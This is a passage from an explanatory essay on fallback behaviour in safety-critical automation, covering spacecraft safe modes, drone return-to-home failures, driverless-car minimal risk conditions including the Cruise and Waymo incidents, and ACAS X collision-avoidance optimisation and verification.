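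New Horizons used both sets of rules. It had one chance to observe Pluto up close, on 14 July 2015, and a radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth. Rogers and Flanigan's *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* describes an "Encounter State" in which the spacecraft would respond to faults without suspending its command sequence. This state would begin seven days before closest approach and end two days after it. The team rehearsed parts of the sequence in flight in 2012 and 2013 because the spacecraft had spent little time under these rules.

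On 4 July 2015, the main computer on New Horizons was compressing data and writing the flyby commands to its permanent memory at the same time. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the two tasks overloaded the processor. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and went into safe mode, because the Encounter State was not due to begin for another three days and the ordinary rules still applied. Controllers regained the signal within 90 minutes. NASA later traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands and found no hardware or software fault.

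The team gave up 30 nonessential observations, out of 496 planned from that day to the end of the close approach, to concentrate on preparing for the flyby. Under the encounter rules, a computer that restarted would have rejoined the sequence after about seven minutes. The team had planned repeats of the most important observations, spaced so that one restart could not spoil every attempt. It had also started the sequence early enough to recover from a safe mode entry just before it began. The encounter rules reduced the spacecraft's protection somewhat, so the team limited them to nine days.

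### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

Safe mode can also destroy a spacecraft that was in no immediate danger. NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. The review board's preliminary report, *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (NASA, 2007), traces the chain of events back to a harmless discrepancy between two computer memories.

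1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, this spacecraft's version of safe mode. They updated its two redundant control systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but the memories no longer matched.
2. In June 2006, operators tried to correct the mismatch and specified the wrong memory addresses. The new data disabled the limits on the solar arrays' movement and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode.
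3. On 2 November, operators sent a command to turn the arrays away from the Sun and keep temperatures under control. With the limits disabled, one array drove against its mechanical stop.
4. The fault protection software treated the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
5. The new attitude exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and it overheated.
6. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the battery's charging current early on each orbit.
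7. The other battery couldn't support the full load, and both probably ran down within 12 hours.

The corrupted antenna direction kept the ground team from finding out. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, the spacecraft had reported a stuck array drive and a switch to the backup controller, but the array seemed to be turning freely again and nothing suggested immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. Engineers discovered during the following week that separate radio science equipment had recorded a faint signal, but by then the batteries were almost certainly empty.

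A spacecraft with two batteries can run out of power if one stops charging. Suppose each battery holds 50 units of energy. The spacecraft draws 30 units from the pair each time it passes through the planet's shadow, and in sunlight the charger can return at most 15 to each. With only one battery charging, the pair loses 15 units per orbit and runs out during the sixth pass through the shadow, between 10 and 12 hours later if each orbit takes two hours. These numbers are invented, but the real spacecraft also lasted five or six orbits.

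The operators mistakenly sent data to the wrong addresses. The board found that they had followed existing procedures, which were inadequate to catch the error. It found no direct evidence that budget and staff cuts had caused the loss, but thought such cuts can increase risk.

A separate weakness in the design was that the programmed safety response, according to JPL, "did not include making sure the spacecraft orientation was thermally safe". Even without a mistake by the operators, an array that really was stuck could have sent the spacecraft into the same attitude, but the antenna would then have pointed at Earth, and the ground team might have noticed the hot battery in time. If the attitude had been safe, the misdirected antenna would still have cut off contact, but engineers would have had much longer than 12 hours to restore it.

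One wrong command had caused both the false alarm and the loss of contact. JPL's 1995 guide does not require fault protection to cover operators' errors, and its minimum standard assumes that faults occur one at a time. These limits keep the software simple. But operators can write to any part of the memory, including the data that the fallback depends on, so a single mistake can disable several protections at once. The board recommended that missions review unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly and check their contingency modes for overheating.

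### Mars Observer and the transmitter that stayed off

Thirteen years earlier, a contingency mode had probably helped prevent engineers from learning what happened to another Mars orbiter. On 21 August 1993, Mars Observer was 68 hours from entering orbit when a stored command sequence pressurised its propulsion system, which required small explosive charges to open the valves. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures Views of Mars from NASA's Mars Observer July 27 1993* (2023) explains that engineers feared the shock would damage the radio if it was on, so they had the transmitter switched off. They expected to hear from the spacecraft 14 minutes after pressurisation, but they never did.

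An independent board considered about 60 possible failures and concluded, in NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), that the most likely cause of the spacecraft's loss was a massive failure in the pressurisation side of the propulsion system. Oxidiser had probably seeped through valves during the eleven-month cruise and mixed with fuel in the tubing. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995), gas and fuel then probably escaped unevenly from under the thermal blanket and set the spacecraft spinning. The fast spin would have triggered contingency mode, which would have interrupted the stored sequence before it reached the command to turn the transmitter back on.

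Safe mode normally stops the sequence, which is sensible if nothing later in the sequence is needed for survival or communication. Here the sequence had temporarily switched off the transmitter, which safe mode needed. Safe mode could have avoided the problem by turning the transmitter on itself, whatever the sequence had been doing.

A working transmitter would probably not have saved the mission, since a spacecraft with a ruptured fuel system was unlikely to reach orbit, but it might have shown engineers what had failed. Without data, the board could not rule out other causes, such as a short circuit in the power system. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that a separate JPL board reached the same general conclusions, although the review teams weighted the explanations slightly differently. The independent board recommended that spacecraft send data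 during critical events and criticised the use of fault-management software that was "not fully understood".

### Drones that fly home and submersibles that surface

A drone can't wait in the air for two weeks. If it loses its radio link, it commonly flies back to a stored home position, where the pilot can recover it. This depends on the stored position being right, just as Mars Global Surveyor's contingency mode depended on its stored antenna direction.

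In 2016, a Vapor 55 drone took off from a beach at Ballina, on Australia's east coast. About seven minutes into manual flight, it lost its data link at a height of 124 feet. Recorded data showed that it switched to "home" mode thirty seconds later. But someone had entered a northern-hemisphere latitude for a reference point on the control station's map. This put the home position about 1,200 km north of the launch point, in the Coral Sea Islands, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation summary, *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55*. The drone flew out to sea and searchers never found it.

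The error did no harm until the link failed, when the pilot could no longer correct it. A check before take-off that compared the distance to "home" with the drone's range could have caught the error, but it would miss a home position that was wrong by only a few hundred metres.

A fault can disable the fallback meant to handle it. In January 2021, the compass on a DJI Inspire 2 drone failed over Darling Harbour in Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the failure made the drone uncontrollable and disabled the return-to-home function meant to stop it flying away. Switching to a fully manual mode might have helped the pilot regain control, but that mode requires a working radio link.

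If something important fails, a submersible can drop a weight and float to the surface, where it can transmit its position and wait for a ship. This fallback needs very little equipment, but under an ice shelf it pins the vehicle against the ice, where it can't send a radio signal and no ship can reach it. In February 2005, engineers from Southampton, England, lost Autosub2, a submersible they had built, under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. Nobody could recover it to examine the fault, so it isn't certain whether an emergency ascent played a part.

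A vehicle under ice has to return to open water before it can surface. If it is 50 km from the ice edge and travels at 1.5 metres per second, the journey takes more than nine hours. It needs battery power, propulsion and navigation throughout, and a failure in any of them may be the reason it turned back. Designers can reserve enough battery for the return, but they can't provide an equivalent of the drop weight, which works even when the rest of the vehicle has failed, so they have to rely more on preventing faults and on deciding how far under the ice to send it.

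### Fixed rules and model-based diagnosis

Mars Global Surveyor's software misdiagnosed both the array and the battery. Most spacecraft use fixed rules instead of diagnosing faults in flight. When a reading stays beyond its limit, it triggers a response that engineers chose in advance. Schulte notes that such rules are fairly easy to understand and test, and that designers can write them without anticipating every scenario. The rules become harder to manage as they multiply. NASA's asteroid probe Dawn had more than 250 monitors and more than 250 response sequences, many of which could switch others on or off.

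In model-based fault protection, the spacecraft carries a description of how its parts behave and uses its readings to estimate their current state. This description is often a state machine, a diagram of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. In one of Schulte's examples, a camera's power switch can be open, closed, tripped by excess current, failed open or failed closed. A rule that detects only a lack of power would treat a tripped switch the same as one that has failed open, although a reset might fix the tripped switch but could not fix the failed one.

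The same approach could have separated the two explanations for Mars Global Surveyor's hot battery:

| | Overcharging | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Battery temperature | High | High |
| Spacecraft attitude | Any | Battery faces the Sun |
| Expected effect of cutting the charge | Battery cools | Battery stays hot |

The power software acted on the temperature alone. Software with a model that included the spacecraft's attitude could have identified sunlight as the likelier cause and turned the spacecraft instead of cutting the charge. But this would have worked only if the designers had included the effect of sunlight on the battery in that attitude. If they had studied that effect, they could also have chosen a safer attitude and left the rules as they were.

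The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared fixed rules with state machines for the Parker Solar Probe, then called Solar Probe Plus. Schulte reports that both could express all the fault protection the mission needed. The engineers found the state machines easier to review but chose the rules for their long flight record. This was reasonable because fault protection has to work the first time the spacecraft needs it.

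Model-based diagnosis has a shorter record. NASA tried Remote Agent on its Deep Space 1 probe as a demonstration rather than the main control software. Remote Agent looked for components whose failure would explain unexpected readings. Cassini's attitude control system also diagnosed faults in flight. Schulte tested a state-machine design on a drone, where it detected propeller vibration, and in six simulated cases of a spacecraft approaching a sample container in Mars orbit. These tests show that the method can work on faults its designers chose, but there are too few of them to compare its reliability with that of fixed rules.

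Onboard diagnosis would help most during critical events. When a spacecraft can safely stop what it is doing, simple rules need only put it in a state where it can wait while people on Earth study its data, for days if necessary. During orbit insertion, the spacecraft has to choose a response that keeps the engine firing, and a wrong diagnosis could lose the mission before anyone on Earth knows there is a fault.

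## Stopping as the fallback for driverless cars

A driverless car has a simpler fallback than a spacecraft or a drone, because it can usually stop within seconds and stay where it is. Stopping takes little more than working brakes, and it gives people time to find out what is wrong. Braking helps even when the car can't stop before an impact, because slowing from 15 metres per second to 5 removes 89% of its kinetic energy.

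These are good reasons to make stopping the default. But a stationary car takes up road space that other people need, so designers also have to specify where the car stops, how it gets there and what it does next.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines its levels of driving automation. It means a stable, stopped condition that makes a crash less likely "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself whenever something fails or it leaves the conditions it was designed to drive in, called its operational design domain. Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive.

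J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stop that reduces risk, which need not be the least risky stop available, despite the word "minimal". The condition will vary with the failure, the design domain and the circumstances. Under a literal reading, a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway has reached a minimal risk condition if its equipment allowed nothing better.

Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that this reading makes the definition of level 4 circular. Read literally, it puts a system at level 4 if the system reliably reaches a minimal risk condition without human help, and counts any stop the system can manage as such a condition. The classic level 3 system, which stops in its lane when the driver ignores a request to take over, would then qualify as level 4.

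Smith would split the term into an attainable condition and an expected condition. The attainable condition is the best stop the system can reach in its present state. The expected condition is the stop a working driving system could reach, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle.

| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane |
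| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys the sensors that check the way to the shoulder | In the lane | On the shoulder |

The driving system has failed only after the deer strike, because a working one could have reached the shoulder. Under Smith's proposal, a car must stop outside the lanes of moving traffic unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. A developer could not lower that standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

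The proposal requires a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith admits is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. But this problem affects only faults in shared parts, while the current definition excludes almost no stops.

Smith has also suggested ranking the places where a car might stop, from an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or a hospital's emergency entrance. In 2021, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* likewise called for hierarchies of conditions, because a driving system can lose its abilities in many ways.

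*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts fallbacks by what the car can still do. A fail-safe car stops at once. A fail-degraded car continues with restricted performance, for example until it reaches the shoulder. A fail-operational car has duplicate equipment that lets it continue at full performance. The quality of the stop therefore depends partly on how much spare equipment the manufacturer paid for, which is the reason for Smith's minimum standard.

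### How the car comes to a stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the drive from the start of the fallback to the standstill. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) lists three kinds of event that can start one: a failure in the driving system or vehicle, a risk of leaving the operational design domain and, at level 3, a person not taking over when asked.

The standard groups manoeuvres by whether they end in a traffic lane or on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements for the two simplest types. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes and holds its course. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. A shoulder stop is more complex because the car has to find a free space and may have to cross other lanes to reach it.

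The difference between the two simplest types matters on a bend. A car at 25 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 78 metres to stop. If the bend has a radius of 500 metres, the road curves away by about 6 metres over that distance, so a straight stop would end well outside the lane. A car of ordinary width would start to cross the lane line after about 30 metres.

If the driving system is too badly damaged to control the car, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop along its path. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the driving system doesn't perform it.

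The best manoeuvre depends on the fault. Suppose a car stopped in a lane has a 1% chance of being hit before help arrives, and a car stopped on the shoulder has a 0.1% chance. If the sensors are working, crossing to the shoulder adds a 0.2% risk, for a total of 0.3%, so the car should cross. If the sensors on that side have failed, crossing might add 5%, so the car should stay in its lane.

According to ISO, the manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest achievable way rather than the quickest. The table below shows why. In it, a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s² after reacting.

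| Robotaxi brakes at | Following driver reacts after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 1.5 seconds | Collision at a closing speed of 9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 seconds | Gap shrinks to 13 metres |
| 3 m/s² | 3 seconds | Collision at a closing speed of about 6.5 m/s |

Gentle braking protects an attentive driver in the car behind, but not a distracted one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) examines remotely driven cars that lose their radio link. It reports that simply braking carries a high probability of a rear-end collision when a human driver is following, even at normal human braking rates. It therefore rejects the argument that braking is the minimal risk condition for a car with nothing better on board, since the manufacturer could have added a dedicated fallback system.

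ISO 23793-1 doesn't cover how to detect a failure or when to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. The standard also prohibits the driving system from returning to normal by itself once the manoeuvre has begun, so the car may block a lane until somebody deals with it, whereas Auto GCAS gives control back to an F-16 pilot within seconds.

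### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, describe the following sequence.

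1. The car detected the pedestrian while she was walking, but it did not classify and track her reliably after the other car had hit her. It began braking so late that it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour before the impact.
2. The software registered a collision but had the pedestrian's position wrong. It classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, when she was in front of it.
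3. The response to such an impact was to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary.
4. One of the car's left-hand cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.
5. The car finally stopped because her body was obstructing a wheel. The software interpreted the abnormal wheel speed as a fault in the vehicle.

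Pulling over is normally the better response, and Smith's minimum standard would usually require it. But pulling over depends on the domain assumption that nobody is in the car's way or underneath it. The software had no direct test for a person under the car, so it used the type of impact to judge whether it was safe to move, and it misclassified the impact. Ranking stopping places by their exposure to traffic would not have helped, because the danger was in moving the 20 feet from one to another.

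Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The earlier threshold formula supports this. Let C be the harm from staying put when nobody is underneath, mainly a blocked lane and some risk of a second collision, and let L be the harm from dragging somebody. If L is 10,000 times C, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.01%. A car that has just hit something it can't identify doesn't have enough information to put the chance that low.

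In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped in similar cases. It estimated that a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a test programme of several million miles could easily have missed the problem.

Quinn Emanuel also criticised how Cruise dealt with regulators. Employees did not mention the dragging in meetings. They played a video of the collision and expected it to reveal the dragging, but poor internet connections interrupted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

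### The Waymo blackout

Two years later, driverless cars caused problems in San Francisco by stopping. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of the city, including traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, after tow trucks had spent hours clearing cars.

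The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the outage, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

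For one car, asking is a sensible precaution. A wrong decision at a junction could kill somebody, and a short wait costs little. The calculation changes when every car draws on the same group of people. Suppose a fleet has N cars, each drives for a time T between requests, and the staff can answer μ requests an hour. If each car waits for a time W, the fleet makes N/(T + W) requests an hour. Once the staff are fully occupied, this has to equal μ, so

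W = N/μ − T.

The next table uses 1,000 cars and invented figures for the rest.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Answers an hour | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 2 hours | 1,200 | Very short | Few |
| Blackout | 15 minutes | 1,200 | 35 minutes | 700 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 15 minutes | 2,400 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, a quarter of the requests | 1 hour | 1,200 | Very short | Few |

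Doubling the staff still leaves 400 cars waiting, whereas cutting requests by three quarters almost removes the queue. The wait also changes abruptly from short to very long, so a system that had coped with smaller outages could fail in a large one without much warning. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

The harm from stopped cars grows faster than their number. If a fire engine can take any of three streets, and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, all three are blocked on one trip in a million. If each street's chance rises to 30%, that happens on nearly 3% of trips. Stopped robotaxis can also trap other robotaxis. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

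Experts who spoke to reporters at the time suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff, because the outage also affected mobile networks. Smith also considered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received, or whether the system for sorting and assigning requests was inadequate. Waymo's later account supports an overload of requests, though it doesn't rule out that poor mobile coverage contributed. The figure of 7,000 crossings shows that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but it doesn't show how many got stuck or for how long.

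Waymo says it made the confirmation rule out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting it to its present scale. After the blackout, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, which is the more effective remedy in the table, but it also removes some of the human checks. Waymo accepted more risk at each junction to reduce the risk of blocking the city. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews.

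The blackout exposes another weakness in the definition of a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 treats temporary stops within the operational design domain as part of normal driving. A car that pauses in a junction to wait for advice may therefore not count as having started a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which case the rules about where such a manoeuvre should end would not apply. Smith argues that a system may belong at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

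### Where stopping does not reduce the risk

Municipal reports and other public records show similar problems on ordinary days. Driverless cars that stopped when they were uncertain have obstructed traffic, got in the way of emergency crews and made streets harder to use for passengers and pedestrians with disabilities. Some cars did not perceive what was happening, some did not find a suitable plan, and some could not carry out their plan. Cars repeatedly failed to recognise who had authority at the scene or to follow a mixture of gestures, speech and signs.

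Such records can't show how often stopping goes wrong, since nobody files a report when a car stops and prevents a collision. But in the cases they describe, the people harmed by a stop are often outside the car, and the decision to stop didn't take them into account. Software that counts only the risk of a crash would rate a stop across a fire station's exit the same as one in an empty side street.

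Stopping works best as a default when the car can get out of the way, the fault affects few cars at once and somebody can soon move the vehicle. An earthquake could remove all three conditions. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, told Axios that the blackout was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". He suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, said the outage was not an unusual case, because California often loses power.

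Remote guidance could shorten many stops, and researchers are working on cars that understand spoken instructions. But remote guidance needs a working network and enough staff, so a car also needs a way to clear the road when either is missing. Driving slowly to the nearest legal parking place would often be enough, as long as the car has first confirmed that nobody is underneath it.

### The UN regulations of 2026

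In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contain similar requirements for countries with different approval systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after sale.

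Neither regulation applies automatically everywhere. The legal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to No. 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so within about a month. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, countries that signed up to the global technical regulations are expected to begin adopting No. 26 into national law, but they can decline if they explain why.

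The regulations use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". The new term fits the old definition better, because "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it was. It also resolves the ambiguity in favour of that weaker reading. Before the change was made, Smith called it unfortunate.

The system must fall back to this condition when it can't safely continue, including at the edge of its operational design domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory papers, a British paper lists the possible causes as collisions, faults, a remote command to shut down, leaving the design domain, and a user who fails to take over. The rules also prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed rewording the accompanying guidance to clarify that normal manoeuvres, such as joining a motorway, remain acceptable even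 if other drivers have to adjust their speed.

One provision in the early 2026 draft would have covered the Cruise collision. After a crash, the car had to remain stationary unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that the rule relies on an officer arriving quickly, which does not happen in much of the United States. The objection is fair, and a car that waits an hour in a fast lane is itself a danger. But dropping the rule would leave collisions like Cruise's uncovered. A better exception would let the car move once a person, at the scene or watching through its cameras, has confirmed that nobody is in the way. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records further changes to the fallback requirements before the June vote.

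Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed revising this item because the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occur while it is reaching the condition. SAE noted that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. A summary on GlobalAutoRegs of the drafting group's May status report names three proposals that the group had accepted as minor amendments, and SAE's is not among them. Rejecting the revision would not by itself require manufacturers to report such stops. In September, Britain still listed the definition of the condition and the duties that follow it, including reporting, as open questions.

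If SAE's reading is right, a car that made a controlled stop across a fire station's exit would count as a success under this item. Regulators would then learn about bad stopping places mainly from complaints or from crashes that followed. Consumer Reports (2026) asked the US regulator for broader reporting. Each incident report would state whether the system had started a fallback and whether it had used remote assistance. Companies would also report miles driven so that the regulator could calculate rates.

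Guidance on applying the regulations may settle some of these points. The drafting committee submitted it in November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Britain has also proposed defining the kinds of remote support and then considering new requirements for systems that do not receive the support expected, as happened to Waymo's waiting cars.

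## Expressing danger as a cost or reward

Auto GCAS acts when an escape is about to become impossible, and a spacecraft enters safe mode when a reading stays beyond its limit for too long. Instead of setting triggers like these, designers can assign a number to each kind of harm and have a computer calculate or learn the behaviour with the lowest expected total. They don't specify when the system should respond, so they have to study the resulting behaviour to find out when it does.

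### How ACAS X decides when to alert a pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, watches nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It follows a large collection of handwritten rules that are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision took nearly six years although it changed very little. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, which uses optimisation to determine its advice.

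The optimisation uses a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices under uncertainty. It has four parts.

- The states describe the encounter. An early version used the other aircraft's relative height, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they might collide and the advisory now on display. Dividing each of these into steps gave about 15 million combinations.
- The actions are the advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and saying nothing.
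- The probabilities describe how the aircraft may move next, including how the pilot responds to an advisory.
- The costs express what the designers want to avoid. In the early version, a near mid-air collision cost 1, an alert 0.0025, strengthening an advisory 0.009 and reversing it 0.008. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

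The expected future cost J of a state s is then

J(s) = lowest value, over all actions a, of [ cost of a in s + average J of the next state ].

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain that the computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In flight, the system looks up its situation in the table once a second and picks the action with the lowest cost.

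The formula resembles the one for V in reachability analysis, but it averages over what might happen next instead of taking the worst case. ACAS X can therefore accept a course that might end in a collision, if the chance is small enough. With the costs above, an alert is worth giving only if it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. This is the earlier threshold C/L, except that the optimisation also includes the option of alerting later.

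Suppose the chance of a near collision is 1% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it alerts now. There is an 80% chance that another second of data will show the aircraft drifting safely apart, and a 20% chance that it will show the risk has risen to 5%, which an alert could then cut to 0.6%.

| Choice | Expected cost of alerts | Chance of near collision | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
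| Stay silent throughout | 0 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Alert now | 0.0025 | 0.1% | 0.0035 |
| Wait a second, then alert if necessary | 0.0005 | 0.12% | 0.0017 |

The optimal choice is to wait, which slightly raises the risk but cuts alerts by 80%. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X when the two aircraft were at nearly the same height. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS never waits in this way. Waiting also keeps the system from starting a climb it would soon have to reverse.

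Putting a cost on alerts can serve safety as well as convenience because, as with Auto GCAS, false alarms can lead pilots to switch the system off. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American monitoring data came during normal operations. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so often on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots frequently switch off its advisories.

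### Tuning the costs

Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the logic for the FAA, set the costs by looking at the behaviour they produced. The 0.0025 cost of an alert is therefore not a measurement of the harm an alert does. The engineers computed a table from the costs, ran it on more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones, compared the results with those of TCAS, and changed the costs. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of this process in fifteen months.

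| Behaviour in the early rounds | Change to the costs | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer reversals |
| Fewer alerts than TCAS, but more orders to climb or descend | Higher cost for alerts, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer disruptive alerts |
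| 54% more orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude | Costs that favour crossing only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer crossings |

In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. Increasing the cost of a reversal made such sequences rarer, but the engineers had to assign an infinite cost to the second reversal to rule them out. An infinite cost is a prohibition, so the engineers had reintroduced some of the fixed rules that the optimisation was meant to replace.

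The final version of ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision to 1.48% of what it would be with no system on board, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. More than half of the remaining risk, 0.81 percentage points, came from near collisions that ACAS X caused, though TCAS caused twice as many.

Tuning can't correct for a situation that the model leaves out. The 2012 version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on parallel approaches, where aircraft fly close together on purpose, because nobody had included such approaches in the model. The engineers later computed a separate table for them.

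Another infinite cost in the early version applied to every alert below roughly 1,000 feet, so the system stayed silent there whatever the danger. This restriction became a public policy issue after an airliner and an army helicopter collided on the approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the accident investigators at the NTSB want new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X. The NTSB also wants to lower the heights below which the system suppresses alerts, and has objected that a bill in the House of Representatives would only require a study of whether this is feasible. A pilot near the ground has little room to follow an order to descend, which is a reason to restrict some advisories more than others, but a single infinite cost restricts them all equally.

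### What formal verification found

Simulated encounters test only a sample of the situations the table covers. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked every grid point of a later version, about 648.6 billion combinations once horizontal movement was included.

1. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for the positions and speeds from which following it would avoid a near collision.
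2. They proved with a theorem prover that the formula was correct, given their assumptions about how the aircraft move.
3. They compared the table's advice at each grid point with the formula.

If the pilot reacts after three seconds, the table gave safe advice or no safe advice existed at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice could lead to a near collision even though another advisory was provably safe.

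In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, descending at the same rate and closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. If both carry on, they pass roughly 1,000 feet apart after about 22 seconds. Instead, the pilot follows the table's advisory not to climb and levels off after gaining another 155 feet. The other aircraft descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. The main cause of the near miss was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers set out to improve.

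The 2.3% overstates the danger because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice a second later. Allowing for one follow-up advisory reduces the count to between about 32 million and 900 million, depending on how the pilot responds. Some of the rest may be situations that aircraft never get into. But the proof also assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft flying in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) dropped the straight-line assumption and treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible move. It proved that a safe manoeuvre exists from suitable starting positions, provided that the other aircraft cannot outmanoeuvre the pilot's own.

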